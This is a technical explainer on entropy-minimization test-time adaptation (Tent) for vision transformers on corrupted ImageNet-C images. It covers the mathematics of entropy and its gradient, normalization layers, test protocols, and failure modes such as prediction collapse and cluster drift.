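# Entropy-based test-time adaptation of vision transformers on corrupted images, and its risks

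## Corrupted images, vision transformers and adaptation without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a trained machine-learning model during use, from the unlabelled inputs it receives. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "tabby cat". A classifier that does well on clean photographs can do much worse on blurred, noisy or foggy ones. This kind of change, which affects how images look but not their correct labels, is called a corruption shift.

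Ordinary retraining on foggy photographs requires labels, but a camera in the field supplies images without them, and whoever runs the model may not have the original training data either. Test-time adaptation needs neither the labels nor the original data. Its most common form, introduced in *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) and known by that name, changes some of the model's parameters so that predictions on the incoming images become more confident. The gains can be large. In *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), a vision transformer classified 31.6% of heavily corrupted images correctly without adaptation and 51.1% with Tent. Adaptation can also reduce accuracy, so the unadapted, or frozen, model is the baseline for comparison.

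### Class probabilities and their entropy

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit z_c. The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a classifier has only three classes: dog, cat and fox. For a clear photograph of a dog, it outputs the logits 5, 2 and 1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. For the same photograph with fog added, it outputs 2, 1.8 and 1.5, which become 0.412, 0.338 and 0.250. The top class is still "dog", but by a small margin.

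Prediction entropy puts a number on that difference:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

With natural logarithms, the clear photograph has an entropy of 0.27 and the foggy one 1.08. Entropy is lowest, at zero, when one class has all the probability, and highest, at log K, when all K classes are equally likely. That maximum is 1.10 for three classes and 6.91 for the thousand classes of ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of this research. Entropy minimization changes the model's parameters by gradient descent to lower H. The formula for H uses no labels, so anyone can compute it on unlabelled images. For the same reason, a prediction of 0.936 for "cat" would have the same entropy as 0.936 for "dog".

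### Vision transformers and CLIP

For years the standard image classifiers were convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, which slide small filters across the image. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) instead applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to pieces of an image. Many adaptation studies use their ViT-B/16 (the "Base" size, with patches of 16 × 16 pixels). This model cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token, and the model adds a learned position embedding to record where the patch was. The model also places an extra token, the class token, in front of the patch tokens. The class token starts out the same for every image and ends up as the summary of the whole image.

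The 197 tokens then pass through 12 identical blocks with different weights. In the first half of a block, self-attention, each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. In the second half, a small two-layer network (an MLP) processes every token separately. A layer norm, defined below, comes before each half, and the block adds the output of each half to what went in:

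z′ = Attention(LN(z)) + z, then z_next = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

One more layer norm follows the last block. A linear classification head then maps the class token to the K logits. The model has 86 million parameters and 25 layer norms.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million captioned images, so that matching pairs got similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. CLIP has no trained classification head. To classify an image, it encodes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and compares the image vector with each sentence vector by cosine similarity. The scaled similarities are the logits for a softmax. The user can therefore change the list of classes by typing new names.

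The scaling affects anything that relies on confidence. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the factor as 100. With this factor, if an image has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat", the logits differ by 3 and "dog" is about twenty times as probable. Some CLIP models use a ResNet as the image encoder and others use a vision transformer such as ViT-B/16, so the name "CLIP" alone does not identify a model.

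### Batch norm and layer norm

Deep networks train more easily when the numbers inside them keep a steady scale. A normalization layer standardizes its inputs and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β. The two main kinds differ in which values they average over.

Batch norm, from Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, averages over images. For one activation with values x_1 … x_m across a batch of m images:

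μ = (1/m) Σ_i x_i, σ² = (1/m) Σ_i (x_i − μ)², y_i = γ (x_i − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a convolutional layer, the average also runs over positions in the image. During training, the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch. For inference, Ioffe and Szegedy replaced μ and σ² with fixed values estimated from the training data, which removes this dependence.

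Layer norm, from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, uses the same arithmetic on a different set of numbers. In a vision transformer these are the d = 768 features x_1 … x_d of a single token:

μ = (1/d) Σ_k x_k, σ² = (1/d) Σ_k (x_k − μ)², y_k = γ_k (x_k − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β_k

Layer norm normalizes each image without using the others in the batch, so its computation is the same in training and in use, and it works on one image at a time. Group norm, which appears in several studies of adaptation failure, is intermediate between batch norm and layer norm because it averages over groups of channels within one image.

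This difference limits how far results on convolutional networks carry over to transformers. A batch-norm network stores statistics of clean images, and replacing them with the statistics of the current test batch is already a strong form of adaptation, even without a gradient step. In the benchmark of Yu and colleagues, this replacement raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.2% to 31.7%. A vision transformer has no stored statistics to replace, so any gain from Tent has to come from changing γ and β.

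### ImageNet-C

The standard test of corruption shift comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and damaged them by algorithm in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (as from bit errors)
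- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the same 50,000 images, or 3.75 million images. Some papers count 19 types because they include four additional ones.

Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged over all five severities, but most adaptation papers use only severity 5, the most severe level. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) does so and cites earlier practice. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, leaves severity 5 out because the damage often hides the object itself. Such an image keeps its original label but may no longer contain enough information to recover it, so no adaptation method can be expected to match the accuracy reached on clean images.

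Hendrycks and Dietterich also asked researchers not to train networks on ImageNet-C, because they wanted to measure how models handle corruptions they have not seen before. Test-time adaptation does train on these images, though without their labels. Its scores therefore measure how fast a model adjusts to a corruption rather than how robust it is before adjusting.

### What each kind of adaptation needs

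Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues sorted the ways of fitting a model to new images by the data and the losses each one requires. (A loss is the quantity that training pushes down.)

| Setting | Original training data | New data | Loss in training | Loss during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | not needed | images and labels | supervised, on the new data | none |
| Domain adaptation | images and labels | images | supervised on the original data, plus a loss that ties original and new images together | none |
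| Test-time training | images and labels | images | supervised plus self-supervised, on the original data | self-supervised, on the new images |
| Fully test-time adaptation | not needed | images | no change to training | unsupervised, on the new images |

Test-time training uses a self-supervised loss, which is based on a task whose answer is known without labeling the image, such as predicting how far the image has been rotated. The model must have learned this task beforehand, so the method cannot start from someone else's ordinarily trained checkpoint. Fully test-time adaptation can start from such a checkpoint, and "test-time adaptation" now usually refers to this setting. Tent, which uses prediction entropy as its loss, is an example.

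Adaptation can be less accurate without the original data. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues tried to adapt a 26-layer residual network trained on handwritten digits to photographed house numbers. Without adaptation, the error was 71.3%. A domain adaptation method with access to the original data cut it to 38.7%, while Tent, which doesn't use that data, raised it to 79.8%. This shift is much larger than fog or blur, but the result shows that adapting with an unlabelled loss can make a model worse from the start.

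### Test protocols, and why they change the score

A method's score also depends on how the test images arrive and on whether anyone resets the model. In episodic adaptation, the model adapts to one image or one corruption and then returns to its original weights. Many published ImageNet-C results reset the model after each corruption. For example, the model adapts to Gaussian noise, its accuracy is recorded, and its weights are restored before it moves on to shot noise. This requires knowing when the corruption changes. In continual adaptation, the weights carry over from each corruption to the next without resets. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), reports that the usual continual test on ImageNet-C has only 5,000 images per corruption. At 64 images per batch, that allows 79 updates per corruption, compared with 782 for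 the full set.

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out three harder conditions. With mixed corruptions, images of all 15 corruption types arrive shuffled together. With batch size one, the model updates after every image. In a class-imbalanced stream, a few classes dominate at any given time, and in the extreme case the classes arrive one after another. Such imbalance can occur in practice, since consecutive frames from a car's camera tend to show the same kinds of object.

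All three distort the statistics that batch norm computes from test images, and Niu and colleagues found that networks with layer norm or group norm were more stable under them. But adaptation still depends on the batch when a network uses layer norm. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation*, tested eight methods on vision transformers and found that many still needed large batches to work well. This is probably because the gradient is averaged over the batch, and with only one image, no other predictions can offset a bad one.

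The benchmark of Yu and colleagues shows how much the protocol matters. They ran the same ResNet-50 at severity 5 with and without a reset before each corruption. The frozen model scored 18.2%. Tent reached 43.8% with resets and 37.1% without, so about a quarter of its gain depended on the resets. EATA, a relative of Tent that skips unreliable images, fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%, so its lead over Tent was 4.5 points with resets and 10.7 without.

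Results are also easy to confuse because they use different severities and metrics. The Tent paper's best-known result, 44.0% on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, is an error rate averaged over all five severities, while the 43.8% above is an accuracy at the highest severity.

A gain from adaptation is also hard to interpret without the frozen accuracy of the same pretrained checkpoint, the set of weights from which adaptation starts. In the benchmark of Yu and colleagues, Tent added 25.6 points to the accuracy of the ResNet-50 and only 19.5 to that of the ViT-B/16, yet the transformer ended higher, at 51.1%, because it had started higher. Checkpoints of the same architecture can differ too, depending on how they were pretrained. The larger ViT-L/16 of Dosovitskiy and colleagues reached 85.3% on clean ImageNet after pretraining on one image collection and 87.8% after pretraining on a bigger one,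 and CLIP's ViT-B/16 learned from captions.

### Two meanings of "collapse"

Papers on failure use the word "collapse" in two senses. Niu and colleagues use it for a model that comes to assign the same class to every image, which they observed in a ResNet-50 with group norm under severe Gaussian noise. This is more precisely called prediction collapse, a term that also covers a model that gives nearly all images one of a few classes. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) uses the word for a drop in accuracy, writing that some methods "collapse to nearly random guessing" at very small batch sizes. Accuracy below that of the frozen model is net harm, regardless of which classes the model predicts.

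A rise in mean accuracy can hide losses on individual corruptions. For Yu and colleagues' ViT-B/16, Tent raised mean accuracy by almost 20 points but lowered accuracy on frost from 26.6% to 20.0%. With ten passes over each corruption's images, the mean rose further, to 53.2%, but accuracy fell to 0.5% on frost and 0.9% on snow. A thousand-class model that always gives the same answer would score 0.1% on these balanced test sets, so prediction collapse is a plausible explanation. Accuracy alone cannot confirm it, because a model that guesses at random would score equally badly.

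Prediction collapse does not always show up as low accuracy. If every image in a stream is a bus for a few minutes, a model that can only predict "bus" is always right during that time, and its errors appear only when other classes return. To tell the cases apart, one has to compare how often the model predicts each class with how often that class occurs. A skew between the two is prediction bias, and prediction collapse is its extreme form.

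## Why prediction entropy is used as the training signal

Entropy minimization comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on some labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-Supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, combined both kinds of example in one loss:

L = (cross-entropy on the labelled examples) + λ · (entropy on the unlabelled examples)

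Cross-entropy, the usual supervised loss, is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The weight λ sets how much the unlabelled examples count.

The entropy term helps if the "cluster assumption" holds, meaning that examples of the same class lie close together, with few examples in the gaps between classes. A model's predictions have high entropy for examples near a decision boundary, where two classes are about equally likely. Lowering the entropy therefore moves the boundary out of crowded regions and into the gaps, which *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) calls low-density separation. If the assumption is wrong, the boundary may settle in a gap inside a single class. A smaller weight λ on the entropy term limits the damage, and Grandvalet and Bengio found that this weighting made their method more robust.

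Tent keeps the entropy term from semi-supervised learning but drops the supervised one. Without labelled examples to determine which cluster is "dog" and which is "cat", it relies on the pretrained weights alone. Much of the argument over entropy is about how reliable those weights are once the images have changed. Even so, Maharana and colleagues describe entropy as the basic objective of most continual adaptation methods, usually combined with other losses.

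### Entropy, errors and corruption

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because of two observations, both made with a residual network on CIFAR-100-C, a benchmark of small corrupted images in 100 classes. Predictions with lower entropy were more often right, which suggests that confident predictions can partly replace labels. Stronger corruption also raised both the entropy and the supervised loss, so entropy roughly indicates how far the images have shifted, even without labels or clean images for comparison.

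*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.929 between the entropy of a batch and accuracy on it, for a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The largest class probability, a simpler measure of confidence, correlated with accuracy about as strongly, at 0.916. Both figures describe whole batches, which can still contain confident mistakes. The main text does not name the dataset, but the neighbouring experiments appear to use ImageNet-A, a set of difficult but uncorrupted photographs, so the correlations may differ on corrupted images.

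These correlations show that uncertain predictions are more often wrong, but not that making a prediction more certain will make it right. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring how entropy and supervised loss changed during adaptation, for all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C. Both fell in most cases, but the changes had a rank correlation of only 0.22, so a large drop in entropy is weak evidence of a large drop in loss. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, Huang and colleagues found that Tent raised mean accuracy on ImageNet-C only from 25.5% to 26.9%, despite the correlation of −0.929.

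### The gradient of entropy

The derivative of H with respect to a logit shows what one step of entropy minimization does to a prediction. Changing the logit z_k changes every class probability:

∂p_c/∂z_k = p_c (1[c = k] − p_k)

Here 1[c = k] equals 1 when c is k and 0 otherwise. The derivative of −p_c log p_c with respect to p_c is −(log p_c + 1), so the chain rule gives:

∂H/∂z_k = −Σ_c (log p_c + 1) p_c (1[c = k] − p_k)

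= −p_k (log p_k + 1) + p_k Σ_c p_c (log p_c + 1)

= −p_k (log p_k + 1) + p_k (1 − H)

= −p_k (log p_k + H)

Suppose a classifier gives dog, cat and fox the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.898, and the gradient is:

- dog: −0.6 × (−0.511 + 0.898) = −0.23
- cat: −0.3 × (−1.204 + 0.898) = +0.09
- fox: −0.1 × (−2.303 + 0.898) = +0.14

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so it raises the logit for dog and lowers the other two. A step of size 1 applied directly to the logits would change the probabilities to about 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08 and reduce the entropy to 0.81. In practice, the step changes γ and β inside the network, which limits how far the logits can move.

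Whether this step helps depends on the true class. The supervised loss falls from 0.51 to 0.39 if the animal is a dog, but rises from 1.20 to 1.41 if it is a cat. The entropy falls by the same amount in both cases. *ZeroSiam* (2025) makes the general point that entropy minimization pushes up the largest logit whether or not it belongs to the true class, so the supervised loss need not fall.

Descent raises the logit of class k when log p_k + H is positive, which means p_k is greater than e^(−H). In the example, this threshold is 0.41 and only the dog class exceeds it. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the threshold is 0.39, so the logits of the two leading classes rise together and stay tied.

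The entropy gradient is zero both when the model is certain and when all K classes are equally likely. In the first case, H = 0, the leading class has log p_k = 0, and every other class has p_k = 0, so every term is zero. In the second, log p_k = −log K and H = log K, which cancel. Entropy is at its maximum there, so further updates amplify any small preference for one class. For two classes, *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues, 2021) reports that the gradient is largest at probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18.

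### Comparison with pseudo-labels

A more obvious way to train without labels is to treat the model's top class as if it were the correct answer. This is a hard pseudo-label, and the loss is −log p_top. Its gradient with respect to logit k is p_k − 1[k = top], which for the example above is (−0.4, +0.3, +0.1). Both methods favour dog, but they give different weight to confident and uncertain images. With two classes, the upward push on the leading logit is:

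| Probability of the leading class | Push from entropy | Push from a hard pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Hard pseudo-labels produce the largest gradients on images where the model's prediction is nearly uniform across classes, which is where its top class is least reliable. The entropy gradient is close to zero on these images.

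Mummadi and colleagues relate the two methods by writing entropy as a cross-entropy whose labels are the model's own probabilities, or soft pseudo-labels. The gradient has to include the change in these labels, because if they stayed fixed at y_k = p_k, the ordinary cross-entropy gradient p_k − y_k would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

Entropy also follows from a more general recipe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes conjugate pseudo-labels, which turn a supervised loss into an unsupervised one by means of a function called the convex conjugate. Cross-entropy can be written as

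log Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_c y_c z_c

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The recipe replaces each unknown y_c with the derivative of the first term with respect to z_c, which is p_c. The result, log Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_c p_c z_c, is equal to H. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, as most are, entropy is therefore the matching unsupervised loss.

There is some theoretical support for soft labels. In *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, Wang and Wibisono (2022) studied a two-class problem with Gaussian data and a square loss. They proved that gradient descent with conjugate labels gets as close as desired to the best predictor, while gradient descent with hard pseudo-labels fails. Because a square loss does not lead to entropy, this result supports conjugate labels rather than entropy in particular.

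Experiments also favour entropy, by moderate margins. On CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity, Wang and colleagues measured an error of 41.2% with hard pseudo-labels and 37.3% with Tent. On CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes, the errors were 15.7% and 14.3%. Their pseudo-label method already ignored predictions below a confidence threshold, so the gap does not come simply from training on low-confidence predictions. Huang and colleagues compared several losses for adapting CLIP and found entropy the strongest and most stable, ahead of pseudo-labels, a contrastive loss and a reward computed by CLIP. But the other losses also improved accuracy, and Huang and colleagues concluded that a signal's exact form matters less than how well it tracks correct predictions.

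Entropy has a weakness at the other end of the table. As adaptation proceeds and most predictions become confident, their gradients shrink, and the less certain images come to dominate the update. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* uses the term "reward collapse" for this fading influence of confident images, which is unrelated to prediction collapse. Mummadi and colleagues proposed a loss that avoids it, the negative log of the odds of the leading class:

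L = −log (p_top / Σ_{c ≠ top} p_c)

The gradient of this loss with respect to the leading logit is −1 at every level of confidence. But the loss has no lower bound, so something else in the model has to stop the logits from growing indefinitely.

### Why shared parameters matter

Entropy minimization on one isolated prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the class that already leads. That removes the uncertainty without changing any answer. Wang and colleagues prevent this by minimizing the average entropy of a batch over parameters that all its images share:

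L(γ, β) = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i)

B is the number of images in the batch. A change to γ or β affects the predictions for every image, so it lowers the loss only if those predictions become more confident on average.

Clearer images can help less clear ones because the model's parameters are shared across images. Suppose fog in every photograph weakens the features that distinguish dogs from cats. In light fog, the model still gives dogs a probability of about 0.6, and the gradient on the leading logit is −0.23, as in the example above. In thick fog, the probabilities might be 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, with a gradient of only −0.007, about 35 times smaller. The lightly fogged images therefore largely determine the update. If the update strengthens the weakened features, predictions for the heavily fogged images improve too, and some may change to the right class. Images the model is already nearly certain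 about contribute little, so most of the useful gradient comes from those it is moderately confident about. A skew toward one class can spread through the shared parameters in the same way.

Wang and colleagues found that such corrections carry over to new images, so the network learns something general about the corruption and does not only become more confident on particular images. They adapted a network on corrupted CIFAR-100 training images, then measured its error on the corrupted test images. The error was 34.2%, compared with 37.3% after adapting on the test images themselves. The training set is five times larger than the test set, and when they reduced it to the same size, the two errors differed by less than 0.1 points.

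Entropy can fall without any gain in accuracy even when parameters are shared. Doubling all the logits in the three-class example lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59 without changing the order of the classes. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) point out that most test-time methods do not train the final classification layer, which makes it harder to inflate the logits. But a vision transformer's last layer norm feeds directly into the classification head, so doubling that layer's γ and β doubles the logits, apart from any fixed bias in the head.

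### Removing the images the model gets right

If confident, correct predictions provide most of the useful signal, adaptation should work much worse without them. Press and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3, which they split into an adaptation set and a held-out set. They removed every image that the model initially classified correctly from the adaptation set, then ran Tent for up to 1,000 updates, measuring held-out accuracy every ten. In further runs, they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 guesses.

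| Images removed before adaptation | Gain in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.38 points |
| True class was the top guess | 10.50 points |
| True class was among the top 10 guesses | 7.88 points |

Tent kept 85% of its gain when it adapted only to images that the model had initially misclassified. The correctly classified images made up 45% of the set, and the model was more confident on them, with a mean entropy of 1.85 against 2.84 for the whole set. When Press and colleagues removed images by entropy instead of correctness, they could also leave out many of the most confident ones with little loss.

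This rules out the simplest explanation, that images classified correctly from the start drive the improvement on the others. The gradient may explain part of the gain. At an entropy of 2.84, the threshold e^(−H) is about 0.06, so descent raises the logit of every class with a probability above about 6%. Adapting on an image can therefore raise the logit of its true class even when another class has a higher probability. This explanation is much weaker when the true class is outside the top ten guesses, yet Tent still gained 7.88 points in that case. Predictions also change during adaptation, so an image that is misclassified at first may be classified correctly, and become useful, a hundred updates later.

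Batch norm may also account for some of the gain. Press and colleagues use a ResNet-50 by default, and noisy images can give it suitable batch-norm statistics even when it misclassifies them. A vision transformer cannot benefit in this way, so it might depend more on its correct predictions.

### Clusters that tighten and then drift

Press and colleagues attribute their result to changes in the images' embeddings, the vectors that the network passes to its final classification layer. In their account, entropy minimization pulls the embeddings into tighter, better separated clusters. At first, these clusters stay close to the embeddings of clean training images of the same classes, and accuracy rises. With many more updates, the clusters move away from the training embeddings, and the classification layer, which does not change, misclassifies more images.

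To test this, Press and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 updates. They used ImageNet-C and two similar collections, and limited the analysis to 16 broad classes that cover about 20% of the images. They grouped the embeddings into 16 clusters with k-means and took two measurements.

The silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. For each embedding, with a the mean distance to the others in its cluster and b the mean distance to those in the nearest other cluster, the score is:

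s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Values close to 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters. The second measurement, shift distance, is the average distance between each cluster centre and the mean embedding of the class of clean images it is paired with. The pairing is the one that makes this average as small as possible.

| | While accuracy rises | While accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | rises in almost all cases | rises in almost all cases |
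| Shift distance | changes little, sometimes falls | grows markedly |
| Correlation with the change in accuracy | 0.70, for the silhouette score | −0.79, for shift distance |

The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases across the two phases, so tighter clusters alone don't show that adaptation is still working. The location of the clusters distinguishes success from failure.

This account helps explain the exclusion experiment. A misclassified dog can still lie near other dogs, and pulling them together can bring the whole group closer to the right region. Press and colleagues compare the process to expectation-maximization, a standard clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and updating the clusters to fit. The pretrained model supplies the starting positions of the cluster centres. In a small simulation, points grouped correctly when the centres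 started in the right places. When the centres started slightly off, the clusters looked good at first but later mixed the classes. The comparison is loose because entropy minimization changes the embeddings themselves, whereas ordinary expectation-maximization works on fixed data.

The evidence is also partly circular, because Press and colleagues define the two phases by whether accuracy is rising or falling. The measurements describe each phase but do not predict when accuracy will start to fall, and that point varied between datasets. The second phase may not always occur, since Press and colleagues cite earlier work in which Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10 had not declined after 100 million images.

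This account remains largely untested for vision transformers. Press and colleagues used a ViT-B/16 only when estimating a model's accuracy from how many of its predictions change during adaptation, and they did not measure the transformer's clusters. A transformer's final classification layer also takes an embedding as input, so the same drift is possible, but the class token and layer norm could change how soon it begins.

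### Equal entropy, different accuracy

A more basic objection is that even a perfect minimum of entropy does not determine the correct labels. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, set this out for a classifier with two classes and a single logit z. The probability of the first class is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and that of the second is 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z). Entropy is the same if the two probabilities trade places, so:

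H(σ(z)) = H(σ(−z))

The entropy depends on the size of z but not on its sign, which determines the answer. Two parameter settings can therefore give different answers on some test images and still both have almost zero entropy, as long as their logits are large in magnitude for every image. This is called underspecification, meaning that several solutions satisfy the objective equally well.

The two solutions can differ greatly in accuracy, which is enough for the objection. Shamsi and colleagues go further and claim that the accuracies must differ unless all the disputed images have the same true label. This is too strong, because if one disputed image shows a dog and the other a cat, a model that labels both "dog" and a model that labels both "cat" each get one right. The objection also extends to many classes, because entropy stays the same under any reordering of the probabilities.

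Adaptation starts from a pretrained model and changes few parameters, so it is unlikely to swap all its dog and cat predictions. The practical question is whether the solutions it can reach differ enough to matter. Shamsi and colleagues adapted a ViT-Base to zoom blur at severity 5, one image at a time, with five random seeds. They used DeYO, an entropy-based method that skips images it classifies as unreliable.

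| Seed | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 1 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 2 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 3 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 4 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

The five runs ended with almost the same entropy, but their accuracy differed by up to 12 percentage points, and the run with the lowest entropy was the second least accurate. Someone without labels could not have used entropy to pick the best run. All five still beat the frozen model, which scored 27.1%, so entropy's unreliability as a guide to accuracy reduced the benefit of adaptation without causing net harm.

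The standard deviation between seeds was 4.8 points for zoom blur, but at most 1.7 for the other 14 corruptions and 0.1 or less for ten of those. For most corruptions, the pretrained weights therefore seem to lead every run to a similarly accurate solution.

Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of the normalization parameters and average their predictions. All copies start from the same pretrained values but use different optimizer settings. An extra term in the loss keeps them from becoming too similar, for example by rewarding differences between their predictions. With one image per update, the method raised ViT-Base's mean accuracy on ImageNet-C to 63.4%, from 60.6% with DeYO. Averaging copies without the extra term already reached 62.2%, so more than half of the improvement came from plain averaging. The effect was largest on zoom blur, where accuracy rose from 38.4% to 54.8%.

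Averaging over several copies of the model makes the outcome depend less on one unlucky run, but it requires updating and running several sets of parameters. The ambiguity remains because none of the copies has access to a correct label. If the pretrained model mistakes snow-covered dogs for wolves, all the copies can become confident in the same mistake.

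## What is updated inside a vision transformer, and how one update runs

Entropy minimization could change every parameter of a model, but Tent changes only the scales γ and shifts β of the normalization layers. Wang and colleagues chose these for stability and speed. Once a model is in use, its trained weights are the only trace of the training data, and large changes to them could erase what the model has learned. The weights also number in the millions and affect the output in highly nonlinear ways, which makes them hard to adjust from a stream of unlabelled images. The scales and shifts act linearly on the features and make up less than 1% of the parameters.

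### One update, step by step

Before the first batch arrives, the optimizer collects every γ and β, and all other parameters stay fixed. With a ViT-B/16 and batches of 64 images, each update runs as follows:

1. The 197 tokens of each image pass through the 12 blocks.
2. The model outputs class probabilities for each image. The top class is its answer, which the user receives at this point.
3. The program computes the entropy of each of the 64 predictions. Their average is the loss L.
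4. Backpropagation works out how L would change with each γ and β, from the last layer norm back to the first.
5. The optimizer moves each γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers L.
6. The next batch goes through the model with the new values.

In a given layer norm, let x̂_k be the standardized value of feature k, so that the output is y_k = γ_k x̂_k + β_k. The gradients in step 4 are

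∂L/∂γ_k = Σ (∂L/∂y_k) x̂_k and ∂L/∂β_k = Σ ∂L/∂y_k

The sums run over all 64 × 197 = 12,608 tokens in the batch, because every token uses the same γ_k and β_k. With learning rate η, the basic update is γ_k ← γ_k − η ∂L/∂γ_k, and likewise for β_k. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues add momentum, a decaying sum of earlier gradients, so one bad batch can influence several later updates.

The answers in step 2 come before the update in step 5, so each update can help only later batches, and the first 64 images get the frozen model's answers. Running a batch through the model again after the update would let it benefit too, but this requires another forward pass. Wang and colleagues tested a method that does this, Conj-CE, in their benchmark *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation*. Conj-CE is otherwise similar to Tent. On ImageNet-C, with a ViT-B/16 and batches of 16, Conj-CE did better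 than the frozen model and Tent did worse. They suggest that consecutive batches differ too much, for example in their classes, for an update from one to suit the next. The second pass did not help on CIFAR-100-C, where the mean error was 45.1% with Conj-CE, 44.2% with Tent and 41.9% without adaptation.

Small steps also take many images to add up. *IMSE* (Baek, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports Tent's results on a ViT-Base for images with Gaussian noise. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 57.6% over a stream of 50,000 images, but only from 46.8% to 48.0% over 5,000, although differences in optimizer settings may have contributed to the gap.

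### From ResNet-50 to a transformer

Wang and colleagues developed Tent on networks with batch norm. In these networks, each step also replaces the stored mean and variance with those of the current batch. The new statistics take effect in the same forward pass, while the new γ and β take effect on the next batch.

On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, a ResNet-50 with re-estimated batch statistics had an error of 49.9%. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 44.0% by also updating γ and β. An offline version, which adapts to all the images before classifying them, reached 42.3%. A network trained in advance on adversarial noise had an error of 50.2%.

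A vision transformer has no batch statistics to refresh, so it adapts through the gradient step alone, and the result depends heavily on the optimizer's settings. Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2022), in *Robustifying Vision Transformer without Retraining from Scratch by Test-Time Class-Conditional Feature Alignment*, found that Tent needed gradient clipping to work on a ViT-B/16. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit, here 1.0, so that no single batch can move the parameters far. With clipping, Tent raised accuracy at severity 5 from 38.1% to 49.4%, although too large a learning rate still ruined the model.

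The optimizer also affects accuracy. In the online benchmark, the frozen ViT-B/16 classified 36.8% of the ImageNet-C images correctly. Tent lowered this to 32.2% with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and to 22.3% with Adam, an optimizer that sets a separate step size for each parameter. Tent can therefore greatly raise accuracy or lower it on the same architecture.

### Why 38,400 parameters can be enough

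Each of the 25 layer norms in a ViT-B/16 has 768 scales and 768 shifts, so Tent changes 25 × 2 × 768 = 38,400 numbers, about 0.04% of the model's 86 million parameters.

These few numbers have a wide effect because a large weight matrix W follows each layer norm. Leaving out the fixed bias, the output of that matrix is

W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) = (W diag(γ)) x̂ + Wβ

where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. Changing γ_k has the same effect as rescaling a whole column of W. In the first half of a block, W prepares the tokens for self-attention and has 768 × 2,304 weights, or about 1.8 million. The 768 scales act on all of them, but only by making each feature count for more or less. They cannot combine features in new ways.

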